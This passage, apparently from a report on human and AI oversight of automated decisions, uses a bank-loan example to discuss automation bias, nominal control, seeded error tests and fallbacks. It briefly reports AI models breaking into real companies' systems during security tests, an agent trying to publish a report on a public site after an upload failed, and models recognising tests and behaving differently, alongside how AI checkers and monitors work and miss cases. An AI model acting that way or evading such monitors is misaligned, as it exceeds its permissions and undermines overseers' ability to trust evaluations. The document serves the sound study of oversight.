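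Other experiments did find that people tended to follow the AI. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés alongside simulated AI models with racial preferences. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants' choices mirrored the AI's bias, and the bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect subconscious bias.

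The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that they believed an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. If the bank's screen lets reviewers agree with one click but requires a written explanation to disagree, they will probably agree more often, regardless of what the files contain.

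A human reviewer can also make a system more acceptable without making it more accurate. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding a human increased the uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate.

### Which tasks suit which overseer

An AI checker is usually the better choice for frequent decisions under written rules. If a bank caps an applicant's debts at a set share of income, the checker can apply the cap to the ten-thousandth file as carefully as to the first. A person probably can't, and Anthropic's study suggests that having a tired person review the checker's decisions would add very little.

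People have an advantage when the right answer depends on something missing from the file, such as the bank's unwritten rule on seasonal income. The bank could send every fruit picker's application to its loan officers, but it would be cheaper to write the rule down and give it to the checker, and results from Yang and colleagues suggest this would work well. Somebody still has to notice that the rule is missing, and that will often be a loan officer looking at a refusal that seems wrong.

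People are also well suited to rare decisions with serious consequences, as long as they have time and good information. A reviewer who gets ten large loan applications a day, with the payslips, the lending rules and the checker's reasons, is much better placed than someone approving commands in the middle of another job. It would also help if the bank asked her about whole policies as well as single files, because she might approve 50 refusals of self-employed applicants one by one, yet object at once to a plan to refuse such applicants more often.

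Discrimination is easier to find in refusal rates than in individual loan files. A checker that applies the same biased criteria as the working AI will pass every biased refusal. Software can easily compare refusal rates for similar applicants from different groups, but someone with authority over the lending rules has to decide whether a difference is justified.

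## How can a regulator tell real control from nominal control?

Two banks can have the same organisation chart, with a named person in charge of every escalated loan decision, even though reviewers at one bank read the files and reviewers at the other click through them. The second bank has nominal control, meaning that a person is formally in charge but cannot or does not affect the outcome in practice. A regulator needs to see demonstrable control, whose effect an outsider can verify from tests and records.

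Companies have an incentive to name a human reviewer even if she changes nothing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that having a person in the process may take a decision outside some of the GDPR's protections. The paper uses "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system look safer than it is. It advises anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it.

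### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2021, the American health insurer Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden's doctor had ordered for his bone pain. One of Cigna's doctors signed the letter rejecting the test as not medically necessary. Van Terheyden, also a doctor, suspected that she had taken little care. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

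Internal company documents show that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims using software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours. The software picked out the claims, and former employees told reporters that the doctors saw no patient records. "We literally click and submit," one of them said. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and nominally a doctor had reviewed each of these claims.

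Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead, including a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty to run the health plan in its members' interests. According to Courthouse News, he rejected the reading that the plan requires only that "a medical director pushes the button", because it conflicts with the plan's plain language. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

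At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so no court has yet found that the doctors worked this way. Cigna has called the original report "misleading and inflammatory" (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

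Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so time stamps that short are almost conclusive evidence of nominal control. Few regulators will get a case this easy. Rucker and Armstrong's *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (2024) describes a less obvious case, that of Debby Day, who reviewed claims for Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day says she did read the files, and found wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases in them. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent. Day's bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she didn't speed up. A regulator who visited that year could have met a qualified doctor doing careful work, and would have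 had to look at her targets to learn that the company wanted her to take less care.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

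The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, discusses a partial example of nominal control in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS reports that American investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's design had not done enough to make sure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was plainly at fault for looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that usually needs no help, which people do badly, and her conviction did not change that job.

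Something similar could happen to a reviewer at the bank. Suppose the bank gives her 300 files a day and she signs a refusal that a careful reader would have overturned. If the regulator looks only at her signature, it will blame her and leave her workload unchanged. So the regulator has to examine her working conditions before it judges her.

### What an overseer must have

The law has no single agreed test yet for telling real control from nominal control. In the UK, anyone judging whether human involvement was "meaningful" must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO will use its draft guidance on meaningful involvement to inform a statutory code of practice on AI, so the ICO's interpretation will probably carry more weight in time. The Dutch data protection authority, which consulted on the question in 2025, says that human intervention must not be merely symbolic,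 and it warns about time pressure and unclear screens.

The EDPS calls oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes. The EDPS does not offer these definitions as legal interpretation, and they would be too strict as a legal test. A reviewer who read every file carefully and rightly agreed with the system each time would fail the test, because she would not have improved any decision. A regulator can fairly demand instead that she would have changed the outcome if it had been wrong.

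To have real control, an overseer needs authority, competence, information, time and the power to change the outcome. Cases from the European Data Protection Supervisor show how an overseer can have some of these and still lack real control. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm worked in practice. Advisers in Polish job centres could override software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

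In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, staff had the power and knowledge to stop a wrong notice. But many processed notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, the last of the four conditions it takes from Sterz and colleagues. A regulator can't inspect intentions, but it can look for this kind of failure by asking to see the targets staff are given.

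The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, turns these ideas into measures an institution can document, including a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and a right to halt the whole system without reprisal. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance. A bank could satisfy most of the checklist with documents alone, so a regulator would have to check whether the bank's practice matches them.

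| What the reviewer needs | What the bank can produce on paper | What the regulator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A job description that permits overrides | How managers treated the people who overrode most often |
| Competence | Training certificates | Her decisions on files with known answers |
| Information | Access to the whole file | Which documents she opened before she decided |
| Time | A guideline of five minutes a file | How many files she closed per hour, and her targets |
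| Power to change the outcome | An "overturn" button | Whether the applicants she sided with received a new decision |

The SCHUFA judgment supports looking at what happens in practice. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the lender to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The EU's Court of Justice relied on that finding, even though the lender was formally free to decide otherwise.

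### Why a 99% approval rate proves little

A regulator can't tell real control from nominal control just by counting how often the human agrees with the machine, although SCHUFA could be read as suggesting this. Suppose that 1% of the cases a reviewer sees are bad. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of cases, only one percentage point fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without looking. If each sees 100 cases a day, the perfect reviewer will have nothing to reject on more than a third of days, and their records for those days will be identical.

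The approval rate is also easy to fake. A reviewer who knows that someone is monitoring it can reject one case in a hundred at random. Her approval rate then matches the perfect reviewer's 99%, but she still misses 99% of the bad cases.

Errors are much more common among the bank's escalated files, where 180 of 278 decisions are wrong, so a reviewer who never overturned anything would stand out. But even there, the override rate doesn't show whether she overturns the right decisions. A perfect reviewer and one who overturned 180 files at random would both have an override rate of 65%. The perfect reviewer would correct all 180 wrong decisions, while the random one would, on average, correct 117, leave 63 standing and overturn 63 correct ones.

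A very high agreement rate is still a good reason to investigate. The EDPS recommends that an organisation presume a system is operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations. A regulator could apply the same presumption and leave the bank to rebut it with better evidence. The EDPS checklist suggests tracking both the override frequency and the error detection rate. The error detection rate is far more informative, but someone has to know which files contain errors to calculate it.

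### Planting known errors

A regulator can tell real control from nominal control with a seeded test, which places a known error in the normal flow of work to see whether the overseer catches it. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of guns and knives into X-rays of real bags. The planted commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers were seeded tests too.

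The arithmetic is simple. If a reviewer misses a share p of bad cases, the chance that she catches n planted ones in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A reviewer who misses at least 1% of errors has at most a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of catching all 300 planted errors. If she catches them all, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, catching all n planted errors supports a miss rate below 3/n at the same confidence. Higher limits need far fewer tests, with 59 catches in a row supporting a miss rate below 5% and 29 supporting one below 10%.

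A single miss would raise the number of tests the bank needs to support a rate under 1% from 299 to 473. Small samples with several misses leave a wide range of possible rates. Auto mode missed 9 of 52 real cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. A true rate of 30% would produce about 16 misses in 52 cases on average, and a rate of 9% would produce about 5. Nine is just within the range that chance could plausibly produce at either rate.

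The bank's reviewers would need 25 hours to read 300 planted files, which is manageable. If the bank planted eight a day, it would need about seven and a half weeks to test the three reviewers as a group and more than five months to test each of them separately. It would also have to plant some correct decisions marked as flagged by the checker, because a reviewer who overturns everything would pass a test that contained only errors. It must also make sure that no planted refusal leads to a letter to a real applicant. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only where this doesn't harm people or the overseers' performance.

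The formula assumes that the planted errors are independent and resemble real ones. Three hundred copies of the same forged payslip are closer to one test than to 300. An overall miss rate can also hide a high miss rate on one type of case. Suppose one planted error in ten concerns a self-employed applicant, and a reviewer misses 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Her overall miss rate is 10%, and only about 30 files in a run of 300 would test for the problem.

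Frequent tests can also change the performance they measure. People search harder when they expect to find something, so a reviewer who sees eight planted errors a day may catch more errors than she did before the testing began. That is useful if the tests continue, and the EDPS lists them as an aid to vigilance. But if a bank runs them for two months before an inspection and then stops, the results will overstate how attentive its reviewers are afterwards.

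### Reading what the checker passed

Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. To find the others, someone has to read real decisions that the checker let through. The EDPS checklist gives sampling 10% of the logs as an example. At that rate, the bank would have to read 972 passed files a day, which would take 81 hours and find about two of the 20 missed errors.

A one-off sample is more practical. If the regulator had skilled readers go through 3,000 passed decisions, they would need 250 hours and find about six errors. Allowing for chance, that would suggest the checker misses between 7 and 42 errors a day. Since it catches 180 a day, its miss rate would be between about 4% and 19%. This is a wide range for so much work, but the estimate would come from real applications, and no one at the bank could have influenced it by choosing easy tests.

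The sample would also show if the checker were much worse, which the reviewers' own records can't do. If the checker were missing 100 errors a day instead of 20, the readers would find about 31 errors in 3,000 files, clearly more than the six expected at 20 a day.

Both methods depend on people who know the right answer. If the readers and the reviewers both misunderstand something, such as seasonal income, neither a sample nor a seeded test will reveal the error.

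### What a record has to contain

A regulator investigating one applicant's refusal can't rely on averages and has to reconstruct how that application was handled. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a plain log is often not enough to answer the legal questions.

He argues that a record can support a yes-or-no finding about a particular event, such as whether a human was able to intervene, only if it classifies the recorded events in the law's terms and contains the relation between them on which the answer depends. That relation might be who had authority over what, when that authority was valid, or which output came from which source.

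Suppose the bank's log shows that reviewer 3 approved a refusal at 14:02. This establishes that she clicked a button, but to tell whether she could have intervened, a regulator would also need to know whether she had authority to overturn that kind of refusal at that time, and how long she had before the letter became final. Similarly, if the log records only the AI checker's verdict of "pass", nobody can tell whether the checker read the payslip or just the working AI's summary of it. The bank would have to record which documents each verdict drew on.

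Protecting a log against tampering doesn't help with this, because it proves only that nobody altered the entries. Janssen predicts that logging more of the same without the missing relations will bring less and less benefit. He has designed an experiment to test his criterion but has not yet published results. Three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions, one using a plain log, one using a log with added links between events, and one using a log with both links and legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, he would accept that his criterion is false or trivial for such cases.

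His claim is also limited in other ways. A record that meets his criterion may still be incomplete or dishonest, and a reviewer who had every opportunity to intervene may still have made a poor decision. The criterion also doesn't cover fairness or discrimination, which depend on patterns across many decisions, so the regulator needs refusal rates to assess them.

### Why an ability to override is hard to certify

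Even an excellent record of past decisions may contain few cases where an overseer needed to step in. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) bases a mathematical model on this problem. Bauer observes that the ability to override a system, which Article 14 requires, can't be seen in the system's output and decays when the system works well, because overseers rarely have to use it. An outsider can see that the company assigned and trained an overseer, but both facts are poor evidence that she can still override the system. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

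He argues that a company can credibly certify its human fallback only by promising to pay if it fails. A company whose reviewers just click would find such a promise too expensive, so clients could tell the two kinds of company apart. For this to work, the payment must be large enough to compensate a client who can't always prove the failure. If the work is worth v and the client can prove a failure with probability θ, the promised payment L must satisfy

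L ≥ v/θ.

On a €10,000 job where failures can be proved 80% of the time, the company has to promise €12,500. If the AI that produced the work and the AI that verifies it use the same underlying model, they share errors and failures become harder to prove. In Bauer's model, this lowers θ, the probability that a failure can be proved. If θ fell to 40%, the company would have to promise €25,000.

The company must also have the money, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise. Many courts refuse to enforce an agreed payment far above the actual loss. English courts have been more flexible since a 2015 Supreme Court decision and ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Keeping a real human fallback might count as such an interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has recognised it. In his model, as long as courts enforce only compensation for actual loss,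 no company can certify its fallback, so clients won't pay extra for one, and courts continue to see no interest worth protecting.

Bauer's model is better evidence that the trap is possible than that any market is in one, because he runs a compliance firm and calibrated the model from legal sources instead of estimating it from data. He also assumes that a regulator can verify the ability to override no better than a client can, which seems too pessimistic. A planted error creates an occasion to override that ordinary work lacks, and the regulator can watch how the overseer responds. The result goes out of date as the overseer's skills fade, so the bank would have to repeat the test. The EDPS checklist also recommends periodically testing people without the system's help, which would show whether they can still judge a loan on their own.

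### Testing an AI checker

The same conditions apply to the bank's AI checker, though some matter less. The checker doesn't get tired or fear a manager, and it rarely runs short of time. The regulator still has to find out what information the checker receives, whether its blocks stop letters from being sent, and how many errors it misses.

Seeded tests take much less of reviewers' time when the checker is a machine. The bank could run 3,000 files with known errors through the checker overnight. If the checker missed 300 of them, the regulator would know that its miss rate on files of that kind was between about 9% and 11%. The bank could also test several hundred files for each type of applicant, enough to find a higher miss rate among the self-employed. It should repeat the test whenever the checker's maker changes the model, because the old results would apply to a product that the bank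 no longer uses.

However, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. This can make test results misleading even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Invented loan applicants tend to have round salaries and tidy documents, and a loan checker that finds such a file odd may examine it more closely than a real one. Its test score would then overstate how well it checks real applications.

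The bank can reduce this risk by taking real files, changing one fact in each and mixing them into the day's applications. It can also compare how often the checker catches planted errors with how often it catches real ones. If it catches 98% of planted errors, but a sample of passed files suggests that it misses 10% of real ones, the planted errors are either easier to catch or recognisable as tests, and the bank shouldn't quote the 98%. The bank and the checker's maker shouldn't be the only ones who choose the test files, because the results depend heavily on that choice. A regulator could keep its own set, but would have to keep it secret so that no one trains a checker on it.

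Using an AI to search the records raises the same concerns. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. It found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Staff came across the transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

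Anthropic then ran a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This works as a small seeded test, but finding all four supports only the conclusion that the miss rate is below about 53%. The result is also weak evidence because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search.

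### What the outside reviewer gets to see

A company that publishes evidence about its controls also chooses what to leave out. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, with access to the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

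Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A bank's regulator should likewise distinguish effective controls from a lack of serious threats. If a checker has never been tested by a wave of forged payslips, a year without large losses is more evidence of honest applicants than of an effective checker.

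Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they could assess the evidence Anthropic had included but could not look for more. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but no conclusions after Anthropic commented.

METR got better terms for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which covered the risks from AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR now had the right to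 disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. An auditor whom the bank pays to test its checker would need at least that right. Otherwise the regulator couldn't tell whether a report looked clean only because the bank had removed damaging information.

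## What can a human fallback do in practice?

Even if the bank's reviewers pass every seeded test, the bank still has to decide when to call on them. A human fallback is a person who takes over from the automated system or reviews its cases. The job differs greatly depending on whether she has to take over in real time when the system stops, decide a case that a checker has escalated, or review a decision after a complaint.

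| Fallback | Time available | Information needed | Skill needed | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over in real time | Seconds | What is happening now and what the system is about to do | Doing the task by hand under pressure | The system carries on, unless it can stop safely by itself |
| Deciding an escalated case | Minutes or hours | The whole file and the checker's reason for stopping it | Judging unusual cases | The case waits, or goes through by default |
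| Reviewing after a complaint | Days or weeks | The file and whatever the applicant can add | Judging the case afresh | The original decision stands |

Companies tend to plan for the person's response and forget the last column. But every fallback fails to respond sometimes.

### Two to four seconds in Tempe

A person who takes over from a machine may have only a few seconds to understand the situation and act. In 2018, an Uber automated test car in Tempe struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The car was coming out of a curve, so even an attentive driver might not have seen her immediately.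 The board calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react. The safety driver looked up from her phone about one second before the impact, which was too late.

The car gave the driver no warning. Fortune (2018) quotes the investigators' preliminary finding that "the system is not designed to alert the operator". Uber had also set the software to suppress emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake for no reason, and relied on the driver to step in. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off during tests because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its braking switched on and the sensors working perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

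Uber had removed an automatic safeguard that would probably have worked, and relied instead on a person with very little to do. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the driver-facing camera. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer.

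The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors. Prosecutors originally charged her with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging app and that, with only one employee in the car, a crash was a question of "when". She fits Elish's "moral crumple zone" only in part, since an attentive driver would probably have had time to act. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that alerts a driver who looks away for several seconds.

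### A safe state that needs no human

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 28 July 2021. No one has to drive, but according to the law firm Luther, a natural person must act as the vehicle's technical supervisor. The German Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the justice ministry), defines the supervisor as the person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it. For example, if a lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle could get past only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle stops and proposes the manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. She doesn't steer, so her work resembles deciding an escalated loan application.

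The vehicle must also be able to reach a "minimal-risk state", in which it stops in as safe a place as possible. According to the text published by the Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, a state inspectorate, the vehicle can do this by itself or when someone prompts it. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the passengers are therefore stuck at the roadside rather than in a moving car that nobody controls.

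Britain's rules also cover a person inside the vehicle. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone in a position to take control of a vehicle that is driving itself. The vehicle may issue a transition demand, which tells her to take over by the end of a set period. Where a vehicle must have this function, the government has to set requirements that, as far as reasonably practicable, ensure the following:

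- anyone who might legally be in charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand;
- the period is long enough for her to prepare and take control;
- the vehicle keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime;
- it alerts her again when the period ends;
- it deals safely with the situation if she still hasn't taken over.

Uber's car in Tempe would have failed at the first step, because it never asked the driver to do anything.

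The Act also says that a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention, so manufacturers cannot count human vigilance as part of a vehicle's ability to drive itself. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, though Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes exceptions, such as after a transition demand. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act allows the government to license operators who have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The operator can be a company, whereas Germany's technical supervisor must be a human being.

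Both countries require a safe state because the person may be ill, asleep or busy, and even a willing person needs time to work out what is happening. The bank can create a safe state much more easily than a carmaker because it can hold a letter until someone has read the file.

Britain hasn't yet put its scheme into practice. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the statement was still a draft in September, according to the *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) by ITS UK, a transport industry body. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the city's first service runs under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. A separate permit route for driverless taxis had existed since May, but no one had used it.

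### The escalation queue

The bank's reviewers have minutes instead of seconds for each case, but they get 278 cases a day, made up of 180 caught errors and 98 false alarms. At five minutes a file, that is 23 hours of work. Five minutes may be enough for an ordinary file, but two AI systems disagree about each of these. A careful reviewer would read the checker's reason, open the payslips and write down her own conclusion. If that takes ten minutes, the daily cases take about 46 hours, enough work for six people.

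Suppose the bank hires the six reviewers, then grows tenfold to 100,000 applications a day without hiring anyone else. The checker now escalates 2,780 cases a day, which would take 463 hours to review at ten minutes each. To finish them all, the reviewers can spend only one minute on each. If they keep to ten minutes, they decide 278 cases a day and leave 2,502 waiting, so after 20 working days about 50,000 people are in the queue.

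The bank might instead raise the checker's threshold for escalating cases, so that it escalates only the 278 a day that the reviewers can handle. But the working AI now makes 2,000 errors a day, so even if all 278 cases were real errors, at least 1,722 wrong decisions would go out each day, compared with 200 when the checker escalated 2,780 cases.

The damage from a backlog depends on what the software does with cases that no human has reviewed yet. If it sends the original decision automatically after two days, about 1,620 of the 1,800 errors that the checker catches each day will go out anyway. The bank's records would list all of them as escalated to a human. If the software holds the letters, those errors do no damage yet, but about 880 people a day whose decisions were correct also have to wait.

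Better technology would reduce the load but not remove it. Eliminating every false alarm would still leave 300 hours of work a day. Halving the working AI's error rate would save about 150 hours and halve the number of errors the checker misses. If the bank does neither and won't hire, it should limit the number of applications the AI decides each day to what its reviewers can support.

The workload is greater if the checker fails. At the original volume, reading one day's 10,000 files would take more than 800 hours, or about 18 working days for the six reviewers. A bank that plans for staff to step in during an outage would in practice have to stop lending for a while, and its plan should say so.

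### When auto mode returns control to a person

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI checker approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. If no user is there, for example when an agent works overnight, the software ends the process.

False alarms aren't independent, because a blocked agent often tries something similar. Several blocks in a row therefore usually mean either that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the checker has misunderstood the task, and the user is in a good position to tell which. The limit of twenty blocks catches problems spread over a whole session. At the same false-alarm rate, an agent would need to take about 5,000 harmless actions to be blocked twenty times by mistake.

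The bank could use a similar count for escalations with a common cause. If the data feed that supplies salaries broke, the working AI might refuse thousands of people, and the checker would pass their files to the reviewers one by one. If the bank paused lending after the checker stopped 30 refusals with the same reason, somebody could fix the feed instead of reading thousands of files.

People are bad at manual approval, which limits its value as a fallback. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests, and a session with twenty blocks is likely to be long. Asking the user a specific question should work better. In one incident Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

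Ending an unattended session is the software equivalent of pulling over. The user may lose a night's work or find a task half done in the morning, but the agent doesn't continue without supervision.

### Reviewing a refusal after a complaint

A person who reviews a refusal after a complaint has days to do it and can learn things that neither AI could have known. A plumber may explain that his income fell for three months because he broke his wrist. An escalation reviewer with the same file would see the fall in income but not the reason, unless she thought to phone him. But the review after a complaint comes late, and by then he may have lost the house he wanted to buy.

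To reach a different verdict, the reviewer also has to disagree with both the working AI and the checker. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest having people record their own view before they see the machine's. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and lets the bank compare the two views later.

Reviewing complaints takes fewer staff than reviewing escalations if few people complain. If the bank refuses 3,000 applicants a day and one in fifty objects, it has 60 reviews to do, which take 30 hours at half an hour each. When a complaint succeeds, the bank should also look for other applicants it refused for the same bad reason, because most of them will never complain.

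### Skills that fade

All three kinds of fallback assume that the person can still do the work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work takes away the practice people need to handle the cases the machine can't, which are usually the hardest.

Medicine provides the closest measurement. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of several hospitals that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, doctors found a certain kind of growth in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The researchers observed ordinary practice instead of running an experiment, so a change in patients or effort could explain some of the fall. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better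 than total flying experience did.

AI can also prevent people from ever acquiring a skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites an experiment in which using AI impaired programmers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, without saving significant time on average. The researcher Jarrahi, quoted in HRD America's *Skill decay*, warns about giving the hardest cases to people who have never solved simple ones. The bank does this, so a reviewer hired next year will see only escalated files and will have little idea what an ordinary good application looks like.

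A better checker can leave staff less able to catch errors when it breaks down. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays to maintain its staff's skills. Skilled staff catch some errors that the checker misses, but a better checker misses fewer, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their numerical example, improving the checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it first breaks down, staff with the better checker catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff with the weaker one. The organisation foresees this loss of skill but decides that practice isn't worth the cost. These figures come from assumptions, not from any real organisation.

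Staff in the example could catch 50.6% of wrong decisions instead of 21.5% by being more suspicious, but their false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 20%. At the bank, they would then hold up 1,960 correct decisions a day instead of 490.

Promising to retrain people after a breakdown doesn't solve the problem, because training takes time to work. If an organisation needs an amount of skill R throughout a breakdown, loses a share d of its skill each period, and has to wait n periods for new training to count, it must start with at least

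R / (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹.

With a 10% loss per period and a wait of four periods, the starting skill must be 1.372 times the required level, R. A bank that needs the skill of ten loan officers would have to start with the skill of nearly fourteen. No study has measured how long retraining takes to restore a reviewer's ability to catch errors. Gan and Gan's example assumes that skill comes back, while Jarrahi thinks that in many cases it doesn't.

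Some regulators therefore require practice. In the United States, an airline pilot needs at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. The operator of a nuclear reactor must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty. The bank could have each of its six reviewers decide 20 ordinary applications a week without seeing either AI's verdict. At five minutes a file, this would take ten hours a week in total, about 4% of their time. If the bank drew the files at random from those the checker had passed, the reviewers would also find about one missed error a month.

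Mitchell and colleagues list regular unaided work among their remedies, along with breaks, rotation between tasks, and keeping the overseer's job separate from that of anyone who gains from an approval. They would also remove targets that reward volume. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer can treat it as a sign that she needs rest or more training. Many of these measures work even when the reviewer doesn't notice that she is tired. But the list draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues recognise that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance.

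They also describe how poor oversight can spread. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can make the system better at producing smooth explanations without improving its decisions. A bank whose checker learns from its reviewers' decisions would have the same problem.

### A fallback that shrinks with evidence

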